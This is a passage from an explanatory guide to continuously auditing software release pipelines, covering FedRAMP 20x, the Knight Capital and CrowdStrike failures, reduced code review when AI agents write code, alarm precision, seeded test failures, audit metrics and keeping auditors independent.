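The rule needs an owner outside the development teams, and each edit to it needs its own review. IT Revolution acknowledges that its 2019 design is a starting point and probably not efficient for a large enterprise. A company could begin with the two or three most important statements, such as the build record and the approval.

### How far FedRAMP has moved

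FedRAMP is the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use. In 2025 it piloted FedRAMP 20x, in which providers replace long descriptions of their security with automated evidence about specific outcomes, called Key Security Indicators. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a report by a pilot participant, describes how manual checks and static documents had not kept up well with cloud software. FedRAMP formalised the new model on 24 June 2026, according to Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), but it did not retire the older route, Rev5.

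By late 2026, the move to machine-readable evidence was well under way but incomplete. According to Knox Systems (2026), which sells FedRAMP services, companies certified under Rev5 had until 30 September to put their documents into machine-readable form, and everyone must follow the new rules from 1 January 2027. But a machine-readable document need not contain an automated test, since a provider could copy a manually written description of its controls into a structured file.

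Even 20x allows some manual evidence. In its second pilot phase, providers had to automate the checks for at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS. Knox counts 61 indicators for services of moderate sensitivity, so a provider would have to automate 43 and could check the other 18 by hand.

In *Key Security Indicators*, FedRAMP asks the provider to list the systems it will check for each indicator, the automated and manual checks it will use, and how often it will do each check. Internal auditors can use this format even if their company never sells to the government. For peer review, the example company could list every repository that can reach production, a nightly query of approvals, and a quarterly rereading of some changes. FedRAMP also found that consistent file formats and clearly defined failure criteria made submissions much faster to review.

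### Testing the pipeline itself

Auditors have to test the pipeline before relying on its records. They can start with its settings, using the baseline method for automated tests. A software company may have hundreds of repositories, each with its own settings, and a single unprotected repository that can deploy to production defeats the control.

The instructions that tell the pipeline which tests to run often sit in the same repository as the code, so a developer could remove a failing test and submit the faulty code in one pull request. The company should require a different group to approve edits to those instructions. Microsoft likewise recommends limiting who can change a pipeline and checking for unauthorised changes and for runs outside working hours. *Uniting IT auditors and DevOps for better business (with love)*, by the Dutch IT company Schuberg Philis, adds the question of whether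 product teams or a separate platform team are responsible for the pipelines.

Next, the auditors list everyone who can bypass the pipeline. The list includes anyone who has administrator rights on the repository or the production servers, can read the pipeline's credentials, or can edit the release rule. The auditors then search the logs for each time someone used these powers. The finding includes administrators who never used them, though they are a smaller problem than those who use them regularly.

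Emergency changes need separate attention because bypassing the normal process may be legitimate. Auditors can check whether a real incident was open, whether someone reviewed the change afterwards, and whether the same teams keep declaring emergencies. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies, which would remove most of the need for a bypass. In the FCA's data, 1.5% of emergency changes led to incidents, slightly below the average. The FCA suggested that staff may be more alert to risk during an emergency. The later review is still needed, because a change that works may still be unauthorised.

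The hardest part is finding routes to production that nobody mentioned, such as direct database edits, remote switches that turn features on, and updates from outside suppliers. A test that starts from the pipeline's records can't find changes that bypassed the pipeline, so the auditors need a record from another source, such as the cloud provider's log of changes to the servers. If that log shows 12,000 changes in a year and the pipeline's records show 11,940, 60 changes arrived some other way.

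### Comparing the records with what is running

Auditors should make this comparison in both directions, checking whether the pipeline deployed everything running on the servers and whether everything in the pipeline's deployment records is running wherever it should be. At the example company, a script could collect the hash of the software on every server each night and compare it with the latest completed deployment.

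| Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The pipeline has no record of the running version | Someone installed it by another route |
| A server runs an older version than the rest | The deployment missed that server |
| A server is missing from the pipeline's list | The company's inventory is incomplete |
| A listed server sends no answer | The server is down, or its reporting has failed |

Companies often release to a few servers at a time, so servers normally run different versions for a while. The deployment record should therefore include the time the rollout is due to finish, and the script should raise an alarm if any server still has the old version after that.

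Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software deployment missed one server. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight's technicians began installing new code in stages on 27 July, on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. One technician didn't copy the code to the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

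The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the function this code used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the code. The new software also reused the signal that had activated the old code. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders without stopping. Knight received 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

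Comparing all eight servers with the deployment record after the last stage and before trading opened would have caught the missing installation. An auditor who checked only three of the servers, chosen at random, would have had a 62.5% chance of missing the faulty one.

Several other pipeline tests would probably have passed. A review of the new code might have found no fault, since the code worked on seven servers. A check that every running version had been approved at some point could also have passed, because the eighth server held software that Knight had once used deliberately. Only a comparison that started from the new release would have shown that something was missing.

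Knight's engineers tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven working servers. This made matters worse, because incoming orders then activated the old code on those servers too. A practice rollback that included the new kind of order would probably have exposed the danger. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls during the previous year, but the SEC found that they mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The staff didn't ask whether Knight needed a control over deployments.

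### When content takes a different route from code

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed their Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its program on those computers. New code went through automated and manual tests before being released to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to "Rapid Response Content", the data that told the program which suspicious behaviour to look for, went through an automated validator but had no staged release.

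CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which specified 21 inputs, and the program, which supplied only 20. The tests didn't reveal this because they used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the 21st input. The file that CrowdStrike released on 19 July was the first that required the program to read that input, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. The validator had approved the file because its check was also based on 21 inputs. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

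Comparing deployed files with release records would have found no mismatch, because customers received the file that CrowdStrike meant to send. The file would also have passed a check that the validator had run and approved it. Examining past releases of this type of content would not have revealed a problem either, since the four earlier ones had worked.

An audit that listed every route to customers' computers and compared the controls on each would have shown months earlier that content skipped the staged release required for code. It wouldn't have found the mismatch itself. But if CrowdStrike had acted on the finding, the faulty file would have gone to a small group first, and far fewer computers would probably have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for content and given customers more control over when they receive it.

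Engineers tend to treat configuration as safer than code because it is easier to change, and many companies review it less. Auditors should base the level of control on what a change can do rather than on the type of file. At an AI developer, an edit to a model's standing instructions may affect every customer within minutes, so auditors should assess it the same way.

### Volume when AI agents write code

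AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, complicate the rule that someone other than the author must approve a code change. If an engineer asks an agent for a change, the repository may list the agent as the author and accept the engineer's approval. One person would then control the change from start to finish, although the records would show two names. The company should count whoever instructed the agent as an author, and auditors can test this by matching agent accounts to the people who started each task.

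*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total pull request volume grew 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

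| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. They warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, so the result does not show that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

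Engineers reverse a change only when they notice a problem and decide to undo the change rather than write a further fix. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all changes grew 1.8 times, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. The number of failures can also grow while the reversal rate stays steady. If 1% of changes need reversing and the volume triples, customers face three times as many bad changes.

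Above all, engineers reverse changes when people notice a fault, while reviewers are most valuable for finding faults that people would otherwise miss. Suppose that 600 of the example company's 12,000 production changes contain a fault. Of these faults, 100 would visibly break the service. Automated tests stop 80 of them before release, and engineers reverse the remaining 20 changes each year. The other 500 faults are quiet, such as an account with too many permissions. Reviewers catch 400 of them, and 100 reach production. If the reviewers stop reading, all 500 quiet faults reach production, but engineers still reverse 20 changes, so the reversal rate stays the same.

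Human code review also appears to be declining at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. He et al. found no such gap in review rates after accounting for author, month and size of change, so heavy users of AI may get less review for everything they submit.

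Fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved or that AI tools now catch the obvious mistakes. The auditors can investigate by having experienced engineers reread a random sample of approved changes. If the engineers reread 100 and find three with faults that a reviewer should have caught, the best estimate is 360 such changes a year. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 75 to 1,000, but even at the low end, a count of reversals could miss all of these failures.

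## Checking that automated tests catch real failures

An automated test can raise a false alarm about a change that followed the rules, or miss a change that broke them. A company soon learns about the false alarms because someone has to investigate them, but it may never learn about the misses.

The example company makes about 1,000 production changes a month. Suppose five of them lack a valid approval from a second engineer. A nightly test catches 90% of these breaches, but it also flags 3% of the other 995 changes, perhaps because some teams record approvals in a different system. On average, the test raises 4.5 real alarms and 29.9 false ones a month. That is about 34 alarms in total, of which 13% are real.

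The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If *b* is the share of changes that breach the control, *s* the share of breaches the test catches, and *f* the share of valid changes it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Breaches are rare here, so precision depends mostly on *f*, the rate of wrong flags. Improving the test until it caught every breach would raise precision only from 13% to 14%, while cutting *f* from 3% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%. The table shows the hours of investigation for both versions, assuming two hours per alarm.

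| | 3% wrongly flagged | 0.2% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a month | 34 | 6.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 13% | 69% |
| Staff hours a month | 69 | 13 |
| Staff hours for each breach found | 15 | 3 |
| Working days a year | 103 | 19 |

If internal audit did all this work itself, the noisier test would use 9% of the 1,150 days an average team has for audits. Many teams have few days to spare. Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 18% of the audit heads in the 2026 North American Pulse survey lost staff in 2025, up from 11% the year before.

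Low precision can still be acceptable. If an undetected breach takes an average of 40 hours to repair later, the noisier test saves 180 hours of repairs a month in return for 69 hours of work. This holds only if people keep investigating alarms properly, which is hard when seven in eight are false. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which auditors could not analyse even modest numbers of alarms, and companies abandoned their systems.

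Precision also falls when a control improves. If engineers became more careful and only one change in 1,000 lacked an approval, the noisier test would still raise about 30 false alarms a month, and 3% of its alarms would be real. A board that saw only the precision figure might conclude that the test had got worse.

### Rule checks before statistical checks

The test of approvals looks for exceptions, which are broken rules. An alarm about a statistical anomaly usually takes longer to investigate because it doesn't point to a broken rule. For example, a sudden rise in production changes could come from an attack, a busy release week or a duplicated log.

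Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, combined the two kinds of test on nine months of procurement records from a health-care company. They first checked individual transactions against the purchasing rules and removed the exceptions. They then used the remaining records to forecast normal activity and treated large departures from the forecast as anomalies. This order matters because a forecast based on faulty records can make later faults look normal.

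The researchers compared four forecasting models. They planted errors in the data to see which ones the models would catch. They also simulated auditors who investigated and corrected errors each day, before the model made its next forecast. They concluded that testing all the records could give better results than older methods, but only if auditors changed their practices to take advantage of the data.

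A simple forecast shows why daily correction helps. Suppose the example company's auditors predict each day's production changes from the average of the previous five days, and flag any day that exceeds the prediction by more than six. The normal number is 33. On Monday, someone makes 30 unauthorised changes, bringing the total to 63, and the test flags the day. On Tuesday, the same person makes ten more, bringing the total to 43. If Monday's 63 stays in the average, Tuesday's prediction rises to 39 and the test misses the unauthorised changes. If the auditors first correct Monday's total to 33, the prediction stays at 33 and the test flags Tuesday.

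If nobody has corrected Monday's figure, the five-day average is 39, and Tuesday's total passes because it is only four higher. If the auditors have removed the 30 unauthorised changes from Monday's figure, the average is still 33, and Tuesday's total is ten above it. An unresolved alarm can hide the next failure, so an audit team that runs statistical tests every night but investigates the results once a month loses part of the benefit of nightly testing.

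The researchers in the procurement study simulated the errors, so they knew where each one was and could count the ones the tests missed, which is rarely possible with real failures. However, the results may not hold for real purchasing errors that differ from the simulated ones. The forecasts may also be less accurate for a company whose workload is less regular than a large health-care provider's.

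### Choosing how many alarms to accept

Some tests give a probability rather than a yes or no, which lets auditors choose how many alarms they receive. Svanberg and colleagues tested this approach on the pension register of SPV, the Swedish agency that manages pensions for government employees. The register contained errors because employers sometimes failed to report that an employee had left, or reported a departure that hadn't happened.

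The researchers had records for 131,039 people, including 6,538 whose entries had later been corrected. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that an entry was wrong, using more than 130 pieces of information about each person. They trained it on nine tenths of the records and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested it on every record. The table shows three of the thresholds they tried. The counts at the two lower thresholds are calculated from the percentages Svanberg and colleagues report.

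| Flag an entry if its probability of error is at least | Alarms | Precision | Known errors caught | Known errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,612 | 73% | 1,177 (18%) | 5,361 |
| 25% | 4,900 | 47% | 2,300 (35%) | 4,200 |
| 10% | 17,600 | 26% | 4,600 (70%) | 2,000 |

The strictest setting has high precision, but it misses four errors in five. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% adds about 3,300 alarms, of which a third are real. Lowering it again to 10% adds another 12,700, of which fewer than a fifth are real. Auditors should look at these additional alarms when they decide how far to lower the threshold, because the overall precision hides how few of the last few thousand are real.

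In principle, an alarm is worth investigating if its probability of being real, multiplied by the harm that investigation would prevent, exceeds the work of investigating it. If an investigation takes two hours and would prevent 40 hours of repairs, the auditors should follow up any alarm with at least a 5% chance of being real. If an alarm indicates that a model update may not have been evaluated, the harm could be so large that even a 1% chance justifies the work. The Swedish researchers couldn't calculate the best threshold for SPV because they didn't know how much work an investigation takes or how much harm it would prevent.

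The real error rates in the register are also uncertain. The researchers counted an entry as wrong only if someone had noticed and corrected it, and they believe most errors remain undiscovered. Some of the 435 false alarms at the strictest setting may therefore have been real errors. For the same reason, the 18% catch rate applies only to the kinds of error that people had found without the model.

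The method needs many past failures to learn from. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against using it below 0.5%. The error rate for the example company's approval rule is at that lower limit. With 60 breaches a year, the company would need almost 17 years to collect 1,000 examples, even if it found every one. Its pipeline would have changed many times by then. A fixed rule suits this control better. Machine learning may work for larger populations with frequent errors, such as customer records at a fintech.

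### Sorting the alarms

Fixing the rule that causes false alarms is usually the easiest way to deal with them. Suppose the example company's auditors investigate a month's 34 alarms and find that four were real. Of the rest, 20 came from approvals recorded in a separate emergency system, eight from automatic updates that the company exempts from review, and two from duplicated log entries. The auditors can make the test read the emergency system, add the approved exemption and remove duplicates. This would eliminate almost all the false alarms without making the rule less strict.

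Better software can also help, though perhaps less. *Technology and internal auditing*, by Eulerich, Eulerich and Bonrath, cites a report that AI agents can reduce false alarms about fraud by 40%. The same reduction at the example company would still leave 18 false alarms a month. The reduction is useful only if the software still flags real problems, so the auditors would need figures for both before buying such a tool.

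Any exemption that suppresses alarms can hide a real failure. Compact's *Continuous Auditing & Continuous Monitoring (CA/CM)* describes a company that built 40 automated controls over purchasing after a bribery case led to a €150 million fine. Staff could suppress future alarms only for specific details set in advance. For example, an exemption created from an alarm about one supplier couldn't cover another. Someone else had to approve each exemption, and internal audit reviewed all of them every year. At a company that changes its software daily, exemptions should probably also expire after a few months unless someone renews them.

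Once the rules are right, the auditors can rank the remaining alarms by their likely consequences. A missing approval for a change to login permissions should rank above a missing approval for a spelling correction. The auditors can make a simple ranking from the type of system, the number of customers affected and the age of the breach.

*Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment* (Li, Chan and Kogan, 2016) ranks alarms by how likely they are to be real. It uses belief functions, which combine uncertain evidence from several sources. In such a system, auditors judge how suspicious a breach of each rule is, and the software combines those judgements into a score for each transaction. It then revises the scores using what auditors find when they investigate alarms. Li's doctoral dissertation reports that the method showed potential to rank exceptions effectively in a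 simulated experiment. This gives the idea some support, but a simulation can't show how well auditors at a real company would judge the suspicion levels.

Real records from an American county give a better sense of the possible gain. According to Svanberg and colleagues, Rozario and Issa used weights chosen by experts to rank 6,980 suspected duplicate payments, of which only seven were real duplicates. Auditors who investigated the top 800 would find four of the seven, while a random 800 would contain fewer than one on average. The ranking helped a lot, but auditors would still investigate 200 payments for each duplicate they found and miss the other three.

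Grouping alarms by cause saves more work. In the Swedish study, the researchers used SHAP, a method that calculates how much each piece of information raised or lowered an entry's score. One employer's records were much more likely to be flagged than other employers', so SPV could ask that employer to fix its reporting instead of correcting the entries one at a time. At the example company, 12 missing approvals from one repository could all result from a single setting. The auditors should fix that setting but still check all 12 changes for harm.

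Each alarm also needs an owner and a deadline. In Compact's example, the person whose action triggered an alarm received it first, because they could usually explain it fastest. A second person, often their manager, reviewed the explanation. If nobody responded in time, the system escalated the alarm in steps of, for example, 30 days, and eventually sent it to the chief financial officer. This order works well for honest mistakes, which made up most of the irregularities the company found, but it also warns anyone who broke a rule deliberately. Alarms that suggest fraud or a bypassed safety control should therefore go to someone independent first. The role-based routing at Siemens allowed this.

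Thirty days is also too long for a company that releases frequently. In that time, the example company ships two model updates and makes 1,000 production changes. More sensible deadlines would be one working day for a missing evaluation and one week for a missing link in a record.

Finally, someone should re-examine a random sample of dismissed alarms. If managers dismiss 360 in a year and 5% of those dismissals are wrong, a sample of 60 has a better than 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The reviewer should see the original evidence, because a manager's confident explanation may make a real breach look harmless.

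### Planting known failures

Investigating alarms shows how many are false, but not how many breaches the test missed. Searching the unflagged changes for missed breaches is slow. In a year, the example company's test would flag about 410 changes and leave about 11,600 unflagged, including six breaches. Auditors would have to examine around 4,600 of the unflagged changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

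A seeded failure is a known fault that auditors plant, with permission, to see whether a test finds it. Because the auditors know how many faults they planted, they can count the misses directly. Suppose they plant 30 and the test finds them all. The true miss rate, *m*, could still be above zero, because a test that misses a small share of failures might happen to catch 30 in a row. The probability of that is (1 − *m*)³⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

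*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The auditors can then be 95% confident that the test misses no more than about 10% of failures like the ones they planted. For the approval rule, that could still mean six missed breaches a year. If the test catches every planted failure, auditors can approximate this upper limit on the miss rate by dividing three by the number of failures planted.

| Seeded failures | Found | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
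|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 30 | 10% |
| 30 | 29 | 15% |
| 60 | 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 300 | 1% |

These limits hold only if the seeds are independent and representative of real failures. Thirty copies of the same missing approval do not meet that condition, because a fixed rule that catches one copy will catch them all. The example company's auditors should vary the fault: an approval that arrived after the release, an author who approved their own change from a second account, an edit made after approval, an approver who had moved teams the day before, and a release through the emergency route.

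Auditors should vary the circumstances in which they plant failures, including the repository, the time of day and whether another alarm is already open. Past incidents at the company and elsewhere are a good source of ideas for failures to plant. The person who wrote the test shouldn't choose all of them, since they would probably think of the failures they had already written rules for.

Auditors can plant most deliberate failures in a copy of the records, where they can't affect customers. This tests the script but not the data feed or the people who respond. To test those, the auditors need to make a few harmless changes in the live pipeline, such as an edit to a code comment that deliberately lacks a second approval. The chief audit executive and a senior engineer would agree on each change in advance, keep a sealed list of the changes, and set a time to remove each one. They should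 also agree how to stop the exercise if staff start an emergency response.

The live seeds measure how long it takes someone to notice and repair the fault. This matters because a correct alarm is of little use if people ignore it, as Knight Capital's staff did with 97 warning emails.

Auditors should also plant valid cases, so that a team can't get a perfect score with a test that flags everything. When the company in Compact's example introduced its purchasing controls at a new site, staff entered some test transactions that should trigger alarms and some that should not. Before each control went live, the project also ran it on the site's real records and adjusted the settings to remove false alarms. Auditors should plant their cases after that adjustment, in case it also removed real alarms.

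A good result doesn't last indefinitely. When engineers move the approval records to a new system, the results from the old 30 seeds apply only to the earlier version of the test. The company could replant a few seeds every month and the full set after any major change to the pipeline or the test.

### Why real failures may be harder to find

People can plant only the failures they think of. Real failures also come from new systems, unfamiliar combinations of old ones, and attackers trying to avoid detection. CrowdStrike's testers and its validator both relied on a wrong assumption about the number of inputs, so test cases based on the same assumption would have passed.

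Faults planted to check an automated test tend to be simpler than real ones. A tester may remove one approval and leave every other record intact. In a real outage, the approval system and the data feed might fail together, removing both the approval and the evidence that it was missing. Staff who know about the exercise may also respond faster than usual.

The difference can be large. Suppose 20% of real breaches are of a kind nobody planted, and the test catches none of them. If its miss rate for the other 80% is at the upper limit of 9.5%, the overall miss rate is about 28%, even though the test found all 30 planted breaches.

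Auditors can partly check whether an automated test catches real failures by looking at failures found in other ways. For each breach that a customer, an engineer or a manual audit finds, they check whether the test had already flagged it. If the test had flagged five of the eight breaches found this way in a year, that suggests it catches about 63% of real breaches, although with only eight cases the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to nine tenths.

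They can use the same overlap to estimate the total number of breaches. If the test found 54, and that was five eighths of the total, there were about 86 breaches and the test missed about 32. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the test and the other people find breaches independently. If both tend to find the obvious ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

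When the test misses a real failure, the auditors should add that failure to the set of seeds. They should then look for related cases, because a rule written to catch one past incident may miss the same fault in a slightly different form.

### Measures for judging the audit function

According to Eulerich, Eulerich and Bonrath, companies have traditionally judged internal audit by measures such as the number of audits completed, how closely the team kept to its schedule, and compliance with professional standards. An automated test can improve all of these without finding a failure. With five other measures, the board can better judge whether auditors find failures and managers fix them, but people can manipulate each of the five.

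| Measure | How someone could improve the figure without improving the work | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay, from a control's failure to its discovery | Count only failures that the automated test found | Include failures found by manual audits, staff and customers |
| Share of releases covered by a test | Combine many small changes with a few important updates | Report each type separately, and take the total from server logs |
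| Precision of alarms | Turn off rules that catch rare but serious failures | Report the share of seeded failures found beside it |
| Time to repair, from discovery to a successful retest | Close an old finding and open a new one for the same fault | Keep the original date, and report the oldest unrepaired failure |
| Repeat findings, the share of repaired failures that return within a year | Reword the finding or avoid testing the repair again | Record the cause, and report how many repairs auditors retested |

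An average detection delay can hide the worst cases. Suppose the nightly test finds 54 breaches after half a day each, and an annual audit finds another six after an average of 182 days. The average delay is half a day if the auditors count only the automated results, but 19 days if they count both. Neither figure includes breaches that nobody ever finds, which would raise the average further. The board should therefore also see the longest delay and the estimated miss rate.

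Coverage can mislead in the same way. If the auditors test all 12,000 production changes and none of the 26 model updates, they can truthfully report that they covered 99.8% of releases. Reporting coverage separately for production changes (100%) and model updates (0%) would show the problem.

It is better not to tie bonuses to these figures. Auditors decide which rules to run and how to classify an alarm, while managers decide how quickly to repair faults and how to record the repairs. If both groups gain from a low number of repeat findings, neither has much reason to look for them. Someone outside the team that produces a figure should recalculate it from the original records at least once a year.

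### Adoption and effects

Compact's 2013 article reports a survey of 718 people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, mostly from internal audit, finance, risk management and company boards. Only 9% said their organisation had embedded both continuous auditing and continuous monitoring, although 83% had at least considered them. The most common obstacle, named by 69%, was knowing too little about the available tools. Compact concluded that organisations saw the benefits but struggled to put a value on them.

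The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because cloud databases and automated pipelines have since made the data easier to access. More recent surveys suggest that interest still exceeds use. In AuditBoard's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025), 74% of audit heads named continuous monitoring as an important technology skill for the future, while 28% reported high or advanced use of data analytics. An auditor can do advanced analysis once a year, so the 28% doesn't measure adoption of continuous auditing. It also can't be compared directly with the 9% from 2013, because the surveys covered different regions and asked different questions.

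The IIA's *The Evolution of Data Analytics in Internal Audit* (2026) finds that audit teams are making more advanced use of analytics and report gains in coverage, insight and efficiency, but still lack some of the data and skills they need. Coverage and efficiency measure how much the auditors examined and how much work it took, but not how many failures they found.

The 2025 overview by Eulerich and colleagues cites research in which technology-based auditing reduced audit time, increased the number of completed audits, and improved risk detection and recommendations. The first two are effects on speed and cost. Better risk detection is closer to what a board wants to know, but it could mean that auditors identified more risks, rather than that they found more failed controls.

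Evidence about failures comes mostly from individual projects. The company in Compact's example found many irregularities with its new purchasing controls, most of them human errors. Compact gives no count from before the project, so any increase is unknown. The Swedish and American studies tested their methods on past records whose errors people had already identified. Their error counts show that the methods can find known errors, but not how many failures a company would find and repair in daily use.

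Even so, there is good reason to expect automated tests to find more breaches than random sampling when breaches are rare and a rule can define them. In a quarter, the example company makes 3,000 production changes, of which 15 lack a valid approval. An auditor who checks a random sample of 60 changes has a 74% chance of finding none of the 15, while the automated test would find 13 or 14. But the auditor might notice problems that the test can't detect, such as an approver who doesn't understand the code.

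A company could measure both effects by running its old manual audit alongside the new test for two or three quarters. The manual auditors wouldn't see the automated results until they had finished. The company would then record how many hours each method took, which failures each method found, and how long each failure had lasted. If the test found most of the failures but missed the most serious ones, it should not replace the manual audit.

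## Keeping auditors independent when they work continuously

A test that runs every night and sends its alarms to managers looks a lot like part of management's job. AT&T's internal auditors faced this objection to the system they used to check billing data. The finance magazine CFO reports that the company tried the system for four years but never fully adopted it, partly because other departments resented it. Vasarhelyi, who led the project, recalled critics inside the company saying, "This is not auditing, it's monitoring," to which his answer was that auditing is supervision.

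Auditors and managers both supervise, and they can run the same script on the same data, but they have different responsibilities. Managers run a check to keep a control working and are accountable when it fails, while auditors run a check to tell the board whether it can rely on what managers tell it. Whoever runs a control can't vouch for it independently, because any fault they report is their own. For example, if the example company relied on internal audit's nightly script as its only defence against unevaluated updates, the script might stop working for three months without anyone noticing. The board would normally ask internal audit to explain such a failure, but internal audit would then be investigating itself.

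Some supporters of audit software wanted it to shut down a transaction system whenever it detected a serious breach. Critics told CFO magazine that this would erase the distinction between auditing and monitoring. A program that blocks unapproved releases is a good control, but management should own it. Auditors can recommend it and then test whether anyone can bypass it.

### Relying on management's monitoring

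The IIA makes management responsible for continuous monitoring and advises auditors to test more where managers monitor little. Auditors can drop tests that duplicate management's monitoring if it reliably covers a whole process. The IIA's standards require the chief audit executive to document the reasons for relying on another team's work. The chief audit executive remains responsible for the conclusion, even if that work turns out to be faulty.

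At the example company, investigating every alarm from the noisier test of the second-engineer rule would take 103 working days a year. If the engineers who maintain the release pipeline ran that test and investigated its alarms, and the auditors spent five days each quarter testing the monitor, internal audit would save 83 days a year.

This arrangement rewards managers for good monitoring with fewer audits, which also gives them a reason to make their monitoring look better than it is. The IIA therefore advises auditors to review the anomalies the monitor has found, what managers did about them, whether the fixes lasted, and who can change the monitor. The table lists five tests based on this advice, with invented results.

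| What the auditors examine | Test | Result at the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare the repositories the monitor reads with all those that can deploy to production | It reads 190 of 200, and the other ten produced 600 changes last year |
| Thresholds | Rerun a past month with stricter limits | The monitor ignores changes of fewer than ten lines, and three of these had no approval |
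| Changes to the monitor | Compare the running version with the approved one, and list everyone who can edit it | Two people who release code can also edit the monitor |
| Response to alarms | Follow 30 alarms from the first warning to a successful retest | Managers closed six without fixing the cause |
| Suppressed alarms | Rerun the year's records with every suppression rule turned off | One rule hid 400 alarms about changes made by AI agents |

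The team that sets alarm thresholds usually also has to investigate the alarms, so it can cut its own workload by raising a threshold. The IIA accepts that thresholds may need to become stricter or looser over time, so auditors should ask for a record of each change, with the reason and the number of past breaches that the new threshold would have missed.

In the invented example, the engineers had written the suppression rule years earlier to exempt routine library updates, which came from automated accounts. AI agents later began using the same kind of account, so the unchanged rule covered far more than the engineers had intended. Reviewing the alarms that managers had dismissed would not have revealed the problem, because no manager saw these 400 alarms.

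Even with a reliable monitor, the auditors should keep some tests of their own. The nightly check of model approvals is worth keeping because it covers only 26 updates a year and takes little work to run, and a missed failure could be very harmful.

### An auditor who approves releases

Suppose managers at the example company ask an auditor to approve each model update before release. The request is understandable because the auditor is independent of the training team and knows the rules well. It may not be unusual either, since *Internal audit standard compliance, potentially competing duties, and external auditors' reliance decision* cites evidence that internal audit functions perform managerial and consulting duties.

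An auditor who approves updates becomes part of the control. At the next audit of release approvals, the audit team would be reviewing its own decisions. If a release went badly, the auditor would have a personal reason to defend the decision to approve it. Under the IIA's standards, auditors are presumed not to be objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months.

The auditor should therefore decline and leave the approval to someone in the second line. They can still attend the release meeting and point out unresolved findings. If managers ignore a serious finding, the chief audit executive can tell the board that day. If the board still asks the chief audit executive to approve releases, the audit charter must record the role and its safeguards. Someone else, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board, must then provide assurance over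 releases. If the role is temporary, this arrangement must continue for 12 months after the role ends, which at this company means another 26 updates.

If the company refuses to let an auditor stop updates, it gives up a check that might have prevented some harm. An auditor who only observes can object, but customers may already be using the update by the time the board responds.

### An audit script that moves to the safety team

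The nightly script that matches model versions to their evaluations works well, and the safety team would like to run it. The IIA supports such handovers but warns auditors not to become responsible for management's monitoring. That could easily happen if the safety team calls the auditor who wrote the script whenever it breaks. After a few months, that auditor would be maintaining a control that internal audit has to assess.

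The handover also shows the safety team what the script doesn't check. *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality on the incidence* (Barr-Pulliam, 2019) describes an experiment by Gonzalez and Hoffman in which alerts revealed an audit tool's weak spots to managers. Managers became more inclined to commit fraud where the tool was a weak deterrent.

The two teams should agree on a date from which the safety team owns the code, the alarms and the thresholds. The auditors keep a separate test, with a few checks the safety team hasn't seen. A different auditor maintains this test, and the auditor who wrote the original script stays out of audits of the safety team's monitoring for a year. The 12-month presumption may not strictly apply, because writing a script is not the same as being responsible for releases. But the chief audit executive must confirm that earlier advice doesn't compromise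 the audit, and a year's break is a simple precaution.

The company then has two scripts to maintain. If only two of its eight auditors can write such scripts, the break leaves one person who can assess the monitor. The safety team also can't use the undisclosed checks in its own work, so it learns about some faults later than it could.

### An engineer who audits their own system

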